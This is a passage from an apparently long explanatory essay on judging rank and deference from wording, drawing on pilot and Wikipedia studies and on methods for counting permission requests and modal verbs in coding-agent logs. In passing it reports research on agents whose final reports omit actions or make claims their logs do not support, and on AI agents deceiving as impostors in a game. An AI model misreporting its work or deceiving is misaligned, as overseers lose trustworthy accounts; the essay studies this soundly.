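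Commands such as "Turn left for the weather" made up 36% of captains' requests and 10% of first officers'. Strong hints made up 11% of captains' requests and 27% of first officers'. A pilot giving a strong hint mentions a problem or a goal, as in "We were assigned 9000 ft", and leaves the other pilot to work out what to do. These differences are much clearer than those in the accident transcripts. Airline custom mattered as well as rank. Commands made up 4.5% of first officers' requests at one airline, but 13% and 14.6% at the other two.

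Fischer sorted the answers by how firmly the wording commits somebody to an action, and one contrast closely resembles the database lines. A pilot who says "I'll call ATC" (air traffic control) "virtually takes the listener's acceptance for granted", while one who says "Do you want me to call ATC?" asks for permission. In a smaller group of male and female pilots with similar experience, 14% of captains' responses were statements of intent like the first, and 14% of first officers' were questions like the second. The captains mostly combined "I'll" with a command or suggestion, as in "Climb immediately to 12,000. Then I'll check our course!" There, "I'll" partly divides up the work.

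The project's final report, Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, gives a fuller comparison for 157 male US pilots, presumably including most of the earlier ones. About a fifth of their answers were about something the speaker would do himself. In these, captains announced the action 91% of the time. First officers asked permission 57% of the time, so they announced the action the other 43% of the time.

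These written answers show only what pilots say they would try first. A first officer whose hint failed might well become blunter. Participation was also voluntary, and only 161 of the 1,000 booklets Fischer sent out for the earlier report came back.

### When danger changes the wording

Fischer's earlier report also shows how a reader who sees only the wording could mistake the effect of danger for a difference in rank. For a small subsample that included ten male captains, Fischer sorted the requests by how risky each pilot had rated the situation. Commands made up 5% of the male captains' requests in low-risk scenarios, 41% in medium-risk ones and 49% in high-risk ones, although their rank was the same throughout. Female captains' choice of request did not change significantly with risk.

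Ten captains are too few to put much weight on the figure of 5%. The larger sample showed a smaller change in the same direction. *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (Fischer and Orasanu, 1999) reports that captains' commands rose from 47% of their requests in low-risk scenarios to 63% in high-risk ones. First officers also became more direct, and their use of statements such as "I think we need to deviate right about now" rose from 4% to 16%. Hints were still their most common choice, so the ranks still differed in high-risk scenarios.

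An agent's work can change in the same way. If the shop's agent spent March tidying test databases and April dealing with outages, its requests might be blunter in April even if its permissions had not changed. A comparison of the two months would first have to match tasks by risk.

Risk did not significantly change how often pilots chose "I'll call ATC" over "Do you want me to call ATC?" The choice between announcing an action and asking permission may therefore be a steadier sign of rank than the choice between commands and hints. But this comparison used only a fifth of the answers, so Fischer could have missed a modest change.

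Captains used both more hints and more commands when correcting serious errors, which also fits politeness theory poorly. The theory predicts that speakers will be more indirect about an embarrassing mistake, because correcting it threatens the other person's face more. Fischer suggests that some captains were thinking of their colleague's embarrassment and others of the size of the error. So a captain's hint could mean that the mistake was either trivial or humiliating.

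Rank also showed less clearly in Europe. Fischer and Orasanu gave the incidents to 376 pilots from three European countries and found the same preferences, but with a smaller gap between captains and first officers. Earlier surveys of pilots' attitudes had led them to expect a larger one. In one group of European first officers, commands became the most common request when risk was high, so an American reader who took commands as the mark of a captain would have misjudged their rank.

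### Wikipedia editors before and after election

The studies of pilots compare captains with first officers, who differ in more than rank. On Wikipedia, researchers can follow the same people as their power changes. Its administrators can block other editors and delete or protect pages. Editors win this status in public elections, so the date of each promotion is on record.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had people rate the politeness of 4,353 requests that Wikipedia editors made to each other. Five raters scored each request as if a co-worker had sent it by email. The researchers then compared requests that contained particular markers. A random selection of requests would have an average score of 0, with 25% in the politest quarter.

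| Marker | Example | Average score | In the politest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 | 78% |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite." | 0.78 | 70% |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you", "Would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 | 53% |
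| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 | 28% |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can you", "Will you" | 0.09 | 27% |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 | 15% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 | 22% |
| Factuality | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 | 13% |

In this table, "deference" means showing respect, for example through praise, not leaving a decision to someone. Deference and gratitude are the strongest markers of politeness. An agent could therefore score very well for politeness by thanking and praising the engineer in every message, without leaving them any decisions. Hedges made little difference. "Could" was much more polite than "can", so a search that counted all modal verbs together would hide that difference.

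The researchers used these markers, along with the individual words, to train a program that predicts politeness. It distinguished the politest quarter of Wikipedia requests from the least polite quarter with 84% accuracy, compared with 87% for human raters. On requests from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, its accuracy was 68%, compared with 81% for human raters. A politeness measure developed in one community can therefore lose much of its accuracy in another, and agent logs differ from Wikipedia more than Stack Exchange does.

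The program then scored thousands of other requests for politeness, from 0 to 1. Before their elections, editors who later became administrators were the most polite, averaging 0.46, compared with 0.37 for candidates who later lost and 0.39 for editors who were not administrators. After the elections, the winners' average fell and the losers' average rose, both to about 0.4.

The change is statistically significant and in the direction politeness theory predicts, but it is only 0.05 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the elections, the average politeness of winners and losers differed by just 0.02, although only the winners could now delete pages. A reader with only the later messages could hardly have used politeness to tell the two groups apart. The evidence for an effect of power is that the two groups' averages moved in opposite directions.

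*Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) had already shown that comparing different people can be misleading. It measured echoing, the tendency to repeat the kinds of small words the other person has just used, such as articles and pronouns. For each kind of word, the score is the probability that a reply contains it when the earlier message did, minus the probability that any reply contains it. If 60% of all an editor's replies contained an article, and 65% of their replies to messages with an article did, the score would be 0.05.

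The theory behind that study predicts that powerful people echo others less. Administrators echoed more than other editors did, which seems to contradict the theory, but future administrators had already echoed more before their elections, so the habit seems to be typical of people who win. Once promoted, new administrators echoed less than they had before, while failed candidates echoed more. Other editors also echoed the new administrators more than they had before the promotion. The largest change came in the second month, perhaps because everyone needed time to get used to the new status.

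When two agents run on different models, one model may have written more bluntly from the start, regardless of what either agent is allowed to decide. Comparisons between administrators and other editors have the same problem.

### Other reasons for the change after an election

Experience has a similar effect. Soubki and colleagues rescored a large collection of Wikipedia discussions for politeness and divided editors by how many edits they had made. Among inexperienced editors, those without administrator status averaged 0.40 and administrators averaged 0.38. Among experienced editors, the averages were 0.36 and 0.34. Experience made about twice as much difference as administrator status in this comparison.

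Experience alone can't explain the election results, because the losing candidates presumably gained experience too, and they became more polite. Regression to the mean is harder to rule out. If voters prefer polite candidates, they will tend to elect people who have recently been more polite than usual for them, and reject some who have been less polite than usual. Both groups would then drift back towards their normal level even if power had no effect, and both averages did move towards the middle. New administrators also have new work, such as warning and blocking people, which may call for blunter messages.

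In 2013, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that on Stack Exchange's largest site, people who had asked a question averaged 0.65 for politeness in their later requests on the same page, while those replying to them averaged 0.52. Among askers, users with low reputations averaged 0.68 and those with high reputations 0.64. Needing something from the reader apparently affects politeness more than reputation does. Differences between communities were also large. Requests about the programming language Ruby averaged 0.59, and those about Python averaged 0.47. An agent that moved from one company's Ruby project to another's Python project might therefore pick up a different tone.

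Wording differed more with experience among men than among women. Soubki and colleagues report averages of 0.41 for inexperienced men and 0.34 for experienced men, but 0.43 and 0.42 for women. Women who were administrators averaged 0.35, close to the experienced men. A rule based on how men's wording changes with experience would therefore miss most experienced women. The researchers add that the effects in their study were generally small, even where statistically significant.

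### Judging one speaker

Nearly all of these results are group averages. On average, captains make blunter requests than first officers, and people make less polite requests after becoming administrators than before. To judge one speaker's rank from their wording, a reader also needs to know how often people of the other rank use the same words.

Suppose a pilot is equally likely to be a captain or a first officer. Based on Fischer's figures for pilots' own actions, a pilot who writes "Do you want me to call ATC?" has a 57 in 66 chance (about 86%) of being a first officer, and one who writes "I'll call ATC" has a 91 in 134 chance (about 68%) of being a captain. Asking permission is stronger evidence of rank because captains rarely do it, while first officers announce their own actions almost half the time. A supervisor who becomes suspicious when an agent writes "I'll run the migration now"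 is therefore relying on the weaker of the two signs.

The calculation also depends on how common each rank is. If only one pilot in ten were a captain, "I'll call ATC" would raise the chance that its writer was a captain from 10% to about 19%, so the writer would still probably be a first officer. Similarly, if agents seldom make decisions that belong to people, most of the agents that write "I'll" will have permission for what they are doing.

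A reader can judge rank more reliably from many messages by one speaker, especially if the messages cover similar tasks at similar risk. Of these studies, the ones that followed editors through an election come closest to this, since they compare people with their own earlier selves. But they report averages over many editors, and average politeness can fall while some editors become more polite. They also start from a known change in power and look for a change in wording, whereas someone reading an agent's log has to infer power from wording. Experience, danger or a new kind of work could have produced the same wording.

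## How to count modal verbs and request forms and detect a shift

Suppose the engineer at the online shop suspects that the agent asks permission less often than it did before a model update. To check, they have to pick out the text the agent wrote, sort it by intended reader, search it for candidate words and decide what each one does in its sentence. Then they can divide the counts by the amount of text and compare the rates before and after the update. A mistake at any of these stages can create a false shift or hide a real one.

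### Finding the agent's own words

Logs label each message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool, but the label doesn't always match the author. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark meant to resemble what people ask of coding agents, started from 1,589 requests in a public collection of coding sessions described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). All were logged as user turns, but more than half contained text that the user had not written. Language models had written 542, nearly all of them plans from the planning mode of the coding agent Claude Code, and other software had inserted or wrapped 273. Counting only the messages labelled "assistant" could therefore miss some of the agent's plans.

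*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) studies agents that write kernels (small programs for graphics chips). To find the human's messages in Claude Code transcripts, it starts with all user messages and removes tool results, automatic reminders and text from "stop hooks" (scripts that run when an agent tries to finish). Cursor transcripts needed a different rule, based on a timestamp tag. If the shop changed harnesses between the two periods, a script written for the old logs could misclassify text in the new ones.

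The next step is to remove quoted material. When an agent opens a file, the contents enter the log as a tool result. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, re-reading its own kernel code accounted for 26% of the characters in one agent's tool results and 82% in another's. Such text inflates the word count and sometimes adds false matches, such as a programmer's comment that "users must not edit this table". Baumann and colleagues removed code, system messages and duplicates before grouping users' prompts by topic. Removing code and system messages suits an agent's messages too, but duplicates need more care. If an agent writes "May I proceed?" fifty times, all fifty requests should be counted, but a sentence that the harness prints above every request is a template and should be removed.

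Removing all the tool calls can also remove requests. Claude Code has a tool for questioning the user, AskUserQuestion, which accounts for 8,601 of the roughly two million tool calls in the SWE-chat data. If a new version of the shop's agent moved "May I run the migration?" from its messages into that tool, a search of the messages would show fewer requests even though the engineer was still receiving as many. Counting these calls separately is safer, where the harness records them. *Ask, Don't Equip* counted 35 structured questions to the human in its Claude Code sessions but could not count them in the Cursor sessions, because the exports did not distinguish them from other text.

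### Splitting the log by reader

An agent writes to the user, to other agents and to itself, and the same words can serve a different purpose for each reader. "May I run the migration?" is a request only if it reaches someone who can answer. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent, a second agent working under the first. "Run the migration and report back" is an ordinary instruction to a subagent. An agent that delegates more will therefore write more commands, even if it has not become more commanding towards the user.

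Written reasoning also needs a separate count, partly because many logs contain little of it. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found reasoning in only 670 of the 5,851 sessions in an earlier release of SWE-chat. The median passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that the logs held summaries of the reasoning. If a company started or stopped showing its models' full reasoning, the rate of "perhaps" in a mixed count could change suddenly. Final summaries also need their own count because they mostly describe finished work and contain few occasions to ask permission.

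### Word lists

The simplest way to find candidates is to search for a fixed list of words. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) used such lists to compare how often people and language models write words of obligation. The researchers put the text in lower case, matched only whole words so that "must" would not match "mustard", and reported rates per 10,000 words. Their lists include both contracted and full forms, such as "can't" and "cannot". If they included only one, an agent that merely stopped using contractions would seem to have changed how often it used modal verbs.

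Counting words from a fixed list is easy and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. One of the model-written stories in that study contains "I couldn't help but smile". "Couldn't" is on the list of negative deontic forms, although here it expresses no obligation or prohibition. Hart and colleagues accept this problem and interpret their counts as showing which modal forms a writer uses, without assuming that every one is deontic.

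In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight language models act as agents in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money, here usually $10, and the other has to accept the result. The researchers searched the models' free-text answers for epistemic markers such as "potentially", "definitely", "I think" and "I believe", using a dictionary they had derived from a collection of human arguments. DeepSeek's model used a wider spread of these markers than the other models, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral's Mixtral used relatively few. The pattern also differed somewhat between answers that split the money equally and those that did not.

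This dictionary measures more than hedging, because it includes both words that strengthen a claim, such as "definitely", and words that weaken it, such as "potentially". If an agent replaced every "potentially" with "definitely", its total would stay the same even though it sounded much more confident. To detect a shift in hedges, a researcher would have to count the two groups separately. They would also have to check the dictionary on text written by agents, since people arguing with each other may use "I think" differently from a model explaining a decision. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's wider range of markers and more varied connecting words, such as "because", indicate deeper reasoning. The counts can't establish that, because a model could have picked up a wordier style of justification without reasoning any better.

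### Grammatical patterns

A parser is a program that works out the structure of a sentence, including which word is the subject of which verb. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found most of the politeness markers in their Wikipedia study by matching patterns in parsed sentences, with word lists to help. This let them distinguish "please" at the start of a request from "please" in the middle. For the shop's logs, a useful pattern would be a question in which "I" is the subject of "may", "can" or "should". It would match "May I run the migration?" but not "The migration may fail."

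A pattern search finds only the forms someone thought to describe. The Wikipedia study used only requests of exactly two sentences, the second ending in a question mark. This made the requests easy to compare, but the same rule would miss "I need your go-ahead for the migration" and "Let me know if I should wait."

Grammar also doesn't settle what a sentence is for. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gathered about 30,000 passages that might contain an agent's plans. These were reasoning passages, plus messages from before the last tool call that contained a numbered list or a phrase such as "I'll" or "let me". A language model found a stated intention in only 27.4% of them. So "I'll" is a reasonable place to start looking for announcements, but most passages returned by a search like this may not contain any.

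### A language model as judge

A language model can use the surrounding messages to classify a phrase as a request for permission, an announcement of an action or something else. How well this works depends on the categories. Researchers usually measure it with kappa, a score for agreement between coders that corrects for chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. It is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

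*Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025) tested GPT-4o on labeling what each turn in a conversation does, using a new set of labels with definitions and examples. *DigitalCoach* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label conversations in which one person teaches another to use software. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a model to classify users' messages to an AI system as collaborative or directive.

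| Study | Human-labelled sample | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* | 105 turns | 0.84 | 0.82 and 0.77 |
| *DigitalCoach* | 200 utterances | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | 100 messages | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The model did worst on the categories that people also found hard to tell apart. Whether a message is "collaborative" depends on an overall impression, and a judge asked to rate messages as "deferential" would probably have the same trouble. A judge should answer a narrower question more consistently, such as "Does this message ask the user to approve a specific action?"

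Broad categories are also easier to label consistently. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, had an open-weight OpenAI model label sentences from online discussions with 51 kinds of speech act. On 85 sentences that they also labelled by hand, kappa was 0.53, and it rose to 0.88 when they merged the labels into five groups. Merging helps only if it keeps the distinction being studied. "I'll run the migration now" and "May I run the migration?" would fall into different groups, since the first commits the speaker to an action and the second tries to get something from the listener. But "May I run the migration?" would share a group with "Approve the migration", so counting that group could not show an agent moving from one to the other.

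A model used as a judge can match human coders well and still label the same utterance differently from one run to the next. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had AI agents play *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. They chose Google's Gemini to label the agents' speech acts because it matched human coders on 72% of a test sample, as often as the humans matched each other. But when they ran it three times on all 34,882 utterances, it gave the same label every time for only 40.9% of them. Milkowski and Weninger call this variation minor because at least two runs agreed on nearly all the rest. It is large, though, compared with the difference they report between impostors and other players, whose utterances were statements of fact 1.7% and 0.5% of the time, respectively.

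### Telling permission from possibility

"May" and "must" are particularly hard to classify because each can be epistemic or deontic. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested whether seven language models separate epistemic uses from "root" uses, which cover permission, obligation and ability. For each sense, they averaged a model's internal representations of the verb over labelled examples, then assigned each new example to the closer average.

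One test used single sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, without context. GPT-2 and Pythia recognised 99% of the epistemic uses of "may", but only 26% and 27% of the root uses. Both were right 89% of the time overall, only slightly better than a program that always answered "epistemic", which would have been right 87% of the time. An engineer who relied on either model would miss most of the requests for permission. RoBERTa, which reads the words on both sides of the verb, recognised 95% of the root uses.

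GPT-2 and Pythia did much better with context, scoring at least 90% on both senses of both verbs when an earlier sentence made the meaning clear. The largest of the seven models has 6.9 billion parameters, so current models may well do better on isolated sentences. Even so, it makes sense to show a judge the messages around a phrase rather than the line alone.

A capable judge can also rely on keywords, as a word list does. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that language models more often decide that a sentence expresses an obligation when it contains a modal expression, even for everyday sentences that they rarely judged to express an obligation without one. Negated forms such as "must not" had a similar effect. A judge with this bias might label "The column must be an integer" as deontic because of "must", although the sentence only describes how the database works.

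### Checking the coding

The three methods work best together. A broad word list or set of patterns can find candidates, a model can sort them, and people can check a sample. The sample should include passages where the search found nothing, because otherwise nobody will notice the requests it missed.

For each labelling task, Baumann and colleagues had two people refine the definitions until they agreed on ten examples. The two then labelled 90 more independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, which gave 100 reference labels. The researchers tested about ten models on these, with several wordings of the instructions for each. The best model sorted users' prompts by purpose correctly 76% of the time.

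*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of what developers ask of coding agents, used three models to code prompts and assigned a code when at least two models chose it. The researchers then examined 179 disputed cases, rewrote the definitions and had the models start again in fresh sessions. Reviewing disagreements exposes vague definitions, but it can miss mistakes that the models share.

Errors matter most when they mostly go in one direction. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the action log supported claims that agents had made about their work. The model accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. They left the resulting figure out of their conclusions. A constant bias would distort a comparison over time less, because it would affect both periods, but the bias may change. Suppose the agent's true rate of requests stays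 at 60 per 10,000 words, but the judge detects 90% of them in the old model's phrasing and only 60% in the new model's. The measured rate would fall by a third, from 54 to 36. The hand-checked sample therefore has to cover both periods, and the coders must not know which period each passage comes from. The judge and its instructions should stay the same throughout.

### Comparing the rates

Suppose the shop's agent wrote 40,000 words before the update, with 240 permission-seeking forms, or 60 per 10,000 words. After the update, it wrote 30,000 words with 120 such forms, or 40 per 10,000. The rate ratio is 40 divided by 60, or about 0.67.

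If the forms are independent, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/240 + 1/120), or about 0.112. Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.83 for the ratio. The whole interval is below 1, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

This result depends on the denominator. If the agent had made the same 240 requests after the update but padded its summaries until the logs reached 60,000 words, the rate would also have fallen from 60 to 40. Requests per session, or per action that needs approval, would show that the fall came from the padding.

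### Sessions as groups

Requests for permission are rarely independent. An agent that asks about one migration will probably ask about the next one in the same session, because it has the same instructions and the same user. If this clustering makes the variance four times larger, the 240 forms carry as much information as 60 independent ones, and the 120 as much as 30. The standard error doubles, and the interval widens to 0.43–1.03. This interval includes 1, so the same counts are compatible with no change.

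A fourfold increase is plausible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report intraclass correlations, the share of a measure's variation that lies between groups, for sessions grouped by code repository. The correlation was 0.082 for the share of an agent's actions that its final report left out. With groups of equal size *m*, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the intraclass correlation. Their data had about 25 sessions per repository, so even a correlation of 0.082 roughly triples the variance. Wording may cluster more or less than these omissions do.

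The problem is worse when groups are unequal in size. Lim and Neo, who also drew on SWE-chat, found that a random sample of 100 sessions from their filtered pool would include about 31 from a single repository. *RealSWE* measures this concentration with an "effective number" of repositories, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. With one share at 31%, the effective number cannot exceed about ten, however many small repositories supply the rest. Instead of sampling at random, Lim and Neo took one session from each repository in turn, up to four from each, so their 100 sessions covered 41 repositories.

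One way to allow for clustering is the bootstrap. The engineer would draw whole sessions at random from each period, with repeats allowed, recalculate the ratio, and do this a few thousand times to see how much it varies. Hart and colleagues did this with pairs of texts written to the same prompt. They also fitted a Poisson mixed model, a regression for counts that lets each group have its own typical rate. For the shop it would be:

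log(expected forms) = log(words) + baseline + period effect + task effect + session effect

Exponentiating the period effect gives the rate ratio, adjusted for the other terms. Such models can be hard to fit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found mixed models unreliable on their data, so they used ordinary regressions with standard errors clustered by repository.

### The mix of tasks

Even a drop too large to be due to chance may not reflect a change in how the agent treats a given task. Suppose the agent uses 20 permission-seeking forms per 10,000 words in routine work and 100 in risky work, both before and after the update. If routine work rises from half of the agent's words to three quarters, the overall rate falls from 60 to 40.

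| Work | Words before | Forms before | Words after | Forms after | Rate per 10,000 words in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20,000 | 40 | 22,500 | 45 | 20 |
| Risky | 20,000 | 200 | 7,500 | 75 | 100 |
| All | 40,000 | 240 | 30,000 | 120 | 60 before, 40 after |

The totals are the same as in the earlier example. The whole drop comes from the change in the mix of work, and within each kind of work the agent asks as readily as before.

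Real agents' questions also vary with the task. Baumann and colleagues found that agents stopped to ask something in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. At those rates, if writing and changing code fell from three quarters of an agent's turns to one quarter, and the rest were explaining or testing, the share of turns with a question would fall by about a third, from 5.8% to 3.7%. Other changes in the mix of sessions might not affect how often agents ask. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20% to over 50% of the collection within months, but Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns whether it wrote all, some or none of the code.

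The engineer can correct for this by calculating separate rates for routine and risky work, or by applying the same mix of the two to both periods. If each kind of work supplies half the words in each period, the rate is 60 both before and after. The engineer should classify tasks by the data and tools involved, without looking at the agent's wording. If "risky" meant whatever the agent had asked about, every risky task would include a request by definition.

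The matched comparison is also too imprecise to rule out a shift. Combining the two kinds of work gives a ratio of 1.0, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 1.25 if the forms are independent. If clustering again makes the variance four times larger, the interval is 0.64 to 1.57, so the agent could still be asking a third less often on comparable tasks. Most of the requests come from risky work, and the logs contain only 7,500 words of it from after the update. The engineer would need more sessions of risky work, since extra words from the same few sessions would add little information.

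## What else changes a model's wording

Even if the engineer compares only similar tasks, a drop in requests for permission can have causes unrelated to who makes the decisions. A software update may bring a new model, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's messages) or both. The engineer may also have started writing more bluntly, or a colleague may have told the agent to act as a junior developer. Any of these can change the number of hedges and modal verbs in a log even if the agent leaves as many decisions to people as before.

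### Habits from training text

Hart and colleagues compared how people and models express obligation by counting seven forms: "must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should". The list leaves out "may", "can" and "could", so the same count in an agent's log would include "We should take a backup first" but not "May I run the migration?"

The researchers used matched texts in four genres. ChatGPT wrote the models' answers to questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rest.

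| Genre | Obligation modals per 10,000 words, model | Obligation modals per 10,000 words, people |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives from news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
| Answers to questions | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Short stories | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| School essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

For the short stories, Hart and colleagues took 150 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a human member, and had GPT-4o write a story for each prompt. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same prompts, instructions and settings, and it used 9.7 obligation modals per 10,000 words. Models from two companies therefore used far fewer of these modals than people did. Deference can't explain the gap, because a short story involves no decision that the model could leave to the reader or make for them.

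Genre also made a large difference. GPT-4o used obligation modals more than three times as often in essays as in stories. Whether models used "need to" more or less often than people also depended on genre. In answers to questions, ChatGPT used it 8.66 times per 10,000 words and people 6.35 times, but in school essays GPT-4o used it 0.3 times and people 7.7 times. An agent that moves from writing instructions to arguing for a design might therefore almost stop using "need to".

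Hart and colleagues think that models have picked up the habits of formal, edited prose, where "have to" and "can't" are rarer than in casual writing. They also consider that companies' later training might make models more restrained, and they can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters for anyone tracking a trend, because a habit from the basic training text would probably persist from one version to the next, while a company could change the effects of later training with any release.

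The gap is clear only across many texts. In a separate collection of 1,925 documents, people again used more obligation modals than models did. But for a random pair of one human and one model document, guessing that the one with the higher rate is human would be right only about 57% of the time. Many short texts, including most of GPT-4o's stories, contain none of the seven forms. Similarly, a single agent run is unlikely to show whether a new model writes differently from the old one.

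Models also differ from each other. Hart and colleagues counted obligation modals in eleven models' replies to Reddit posts that ask who was in the wrong in a dispute. The rates ranged from 11.9 per 10,000 words for a small Mistral model to 33.5 for Google's Gemini, while people averaged 51.0. GPT-4o used 13.9 and its successor, GPT-5, used 18.9, about a third more on the same posts. Other researchers had collected these replies, so the models' settings may not have matched.

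All these models are now old. GPT-4o and most of the newest models in the 1,925 documents date from 2024, and Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5. Hart and colleagues say that the gap could shrink, persist or reverse in later models, so their figures are better evidence that model versions differ than of how current agents write.

### House style and politeness

Companies sometimes announce that a new model writes differently. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as more direct than earlier models and likely to skip detailed summaries. Its logs would then contain fewer sentences like "I ran the migration".

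A model can be direct and still check with the user. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes the GPT-6.2 Astra model as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models", but also says that if a request is ambiguous, Astra may suggest a next step and wait for the user to agree. These are the company's own descriptions, without measurements, but they suggest that Astra's directness may not be a sign of independence.

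Models can also sound deferential when the situation doesn't call for it. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had 156 people and three models write feedback on things like a presentation or a song. Each scenario gave the speaker's true opinion as a rating from zero to three hearts. As the opinion improved, people relied less on hedges and indirect phrasing, which politeness theory treats as ways to avoid imposing on the listener. The models used more of these than people did even when giving praise, which imposes little on the listener. An indirectly phrased request is therefore weaker evidence of concern about imposing when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.

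Companies train models partly on people's preferences, which could explain the hedging if people prefer hedged feedback. Other people did prefer the models' feedback to the human feedback in 66% of comparisons, but Zhao and Hawkins found no significant difference in politeness strategies between the preferred and rejected responses, so people may have liked the models' feedback for other reasons. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are also several generations old.

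### Stock phrases

Some hedges are habits of one company's models. The essay *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* compares answers to the question "Do you think you are conscious?" Claude Opus 4.5 said it found the question "genuinely uncertain", while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said they did not think they were conscious. The essay also reports that Claude hedges this way in unrelated conversations.

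The essay quotes Anthropic's Kyle Fish, who said that the company aims for Claude to express uncertainty about its experience because Anthropic is itself uncertain. It also quotes the system card (a technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which says that Anthropic's researchers traced examples of these hedges to the training data and often found material about Claude's character, especially about uncertainty over consciousness. They called the model's attraction to the subject excessive and "in some cases overly performative". If an agent writes "I'm genuinely uncertain whether the migration is safe", the words "I'm genuinely uncertain" may therefore come more from training about consciousness than from anything about the database. The hedge may or may not also match the model's internal confidence.

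Anthropic has also tried to suppress the word. In the February prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published in *System Prompts* (2026), Anthropic tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 has no such line. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, includes the line, with the explanation that these words "come off as disingenuous". A count of "genuinely" in Claude's chats during 2026 would therefore partly reflect Anthropic's edits. The prompts apply only to the chat apps, so agents that use the model through Anthropic's API would not receive them.

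Closing questions may be a habit too. The blog post *Whatever You Prefer* argues that training teaches models to end with phrases such as "Does that sound good?" and that they keep doing so when no person is there. In its made-up example, a coding agent reviewing its own work finds a bug, hedges about it and asks "What do you think?", although only the agent will read the question. The post mentions controlled experiments but gives no results, so the idea is plausible but has little evidence behind it. It would be easy to check in real logs by counting the questions that no person could have answered.

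### Instructions from developers

Some instructions change only what an agent writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests telling the model to send the user a short message before its first tool call, acknowledging the request and stating the first step. A developer who adds this instruction will probably see many more sentences like "I'll check the table structure first". The agent would have checked the structure anyway, and the user still has as much say in the work.

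Hedges can disappear because an agent has checked its work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that developers may need to change their prompts because the model behaves differently from Claude Opus 4.8. For long tasks, it suggests telling the agent to compare each claim in a progress report with a tool result, admit what it has not verified, and state finished work "plainly without hedging". "I think the migration finished" should then become "The migration finished" once the agent has checked. It also suggests telling the agent to ask and stop when it needs the user, "rather than ending on a promise". That could turn "I'll run the migration once you confirm" into "May I run the migration?", though the engineer decides in both cases.

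Other instructions change which decisions the agent brings to people. OpenAI suggests a prompt for GPT-6.2 that has the agent take authorized next steps itself instead of handing routine decisions back to the user. The agent still has to stop before destructive or irreversible actions and for decisions the user needs to make. A related prompt tells the agent not to "stop after describing what you could do". Lines like "I could run the migration next" should become rare under these prompts. The agent has more autonomy but is no less deferential, because the developer chose which decisions it should make.

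A rule about layout can also affect a model's wording. The commentary *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) attributes the style of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, which it describes as "short, curt points compressed into dense paragraphs", partly to an older rule against bullet points. Such compressed text has little room for hedges like "I think" or polite requests like "would you mind". This is one reader's impression rather than a measurement.

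Developers also change prompts without changing the model. Willison (2026) notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 had one prompt in October 2025 and another in January 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated 9 November, but the company already listed Opus 5 among its models on 1 September.

Sometimes a model and its system prompt change together. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but a test of whether code works would not detect a change of tone. Outsiders may struggle to tell which change altered the wording because, as Willison notes, Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code.

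### The user's phrasing

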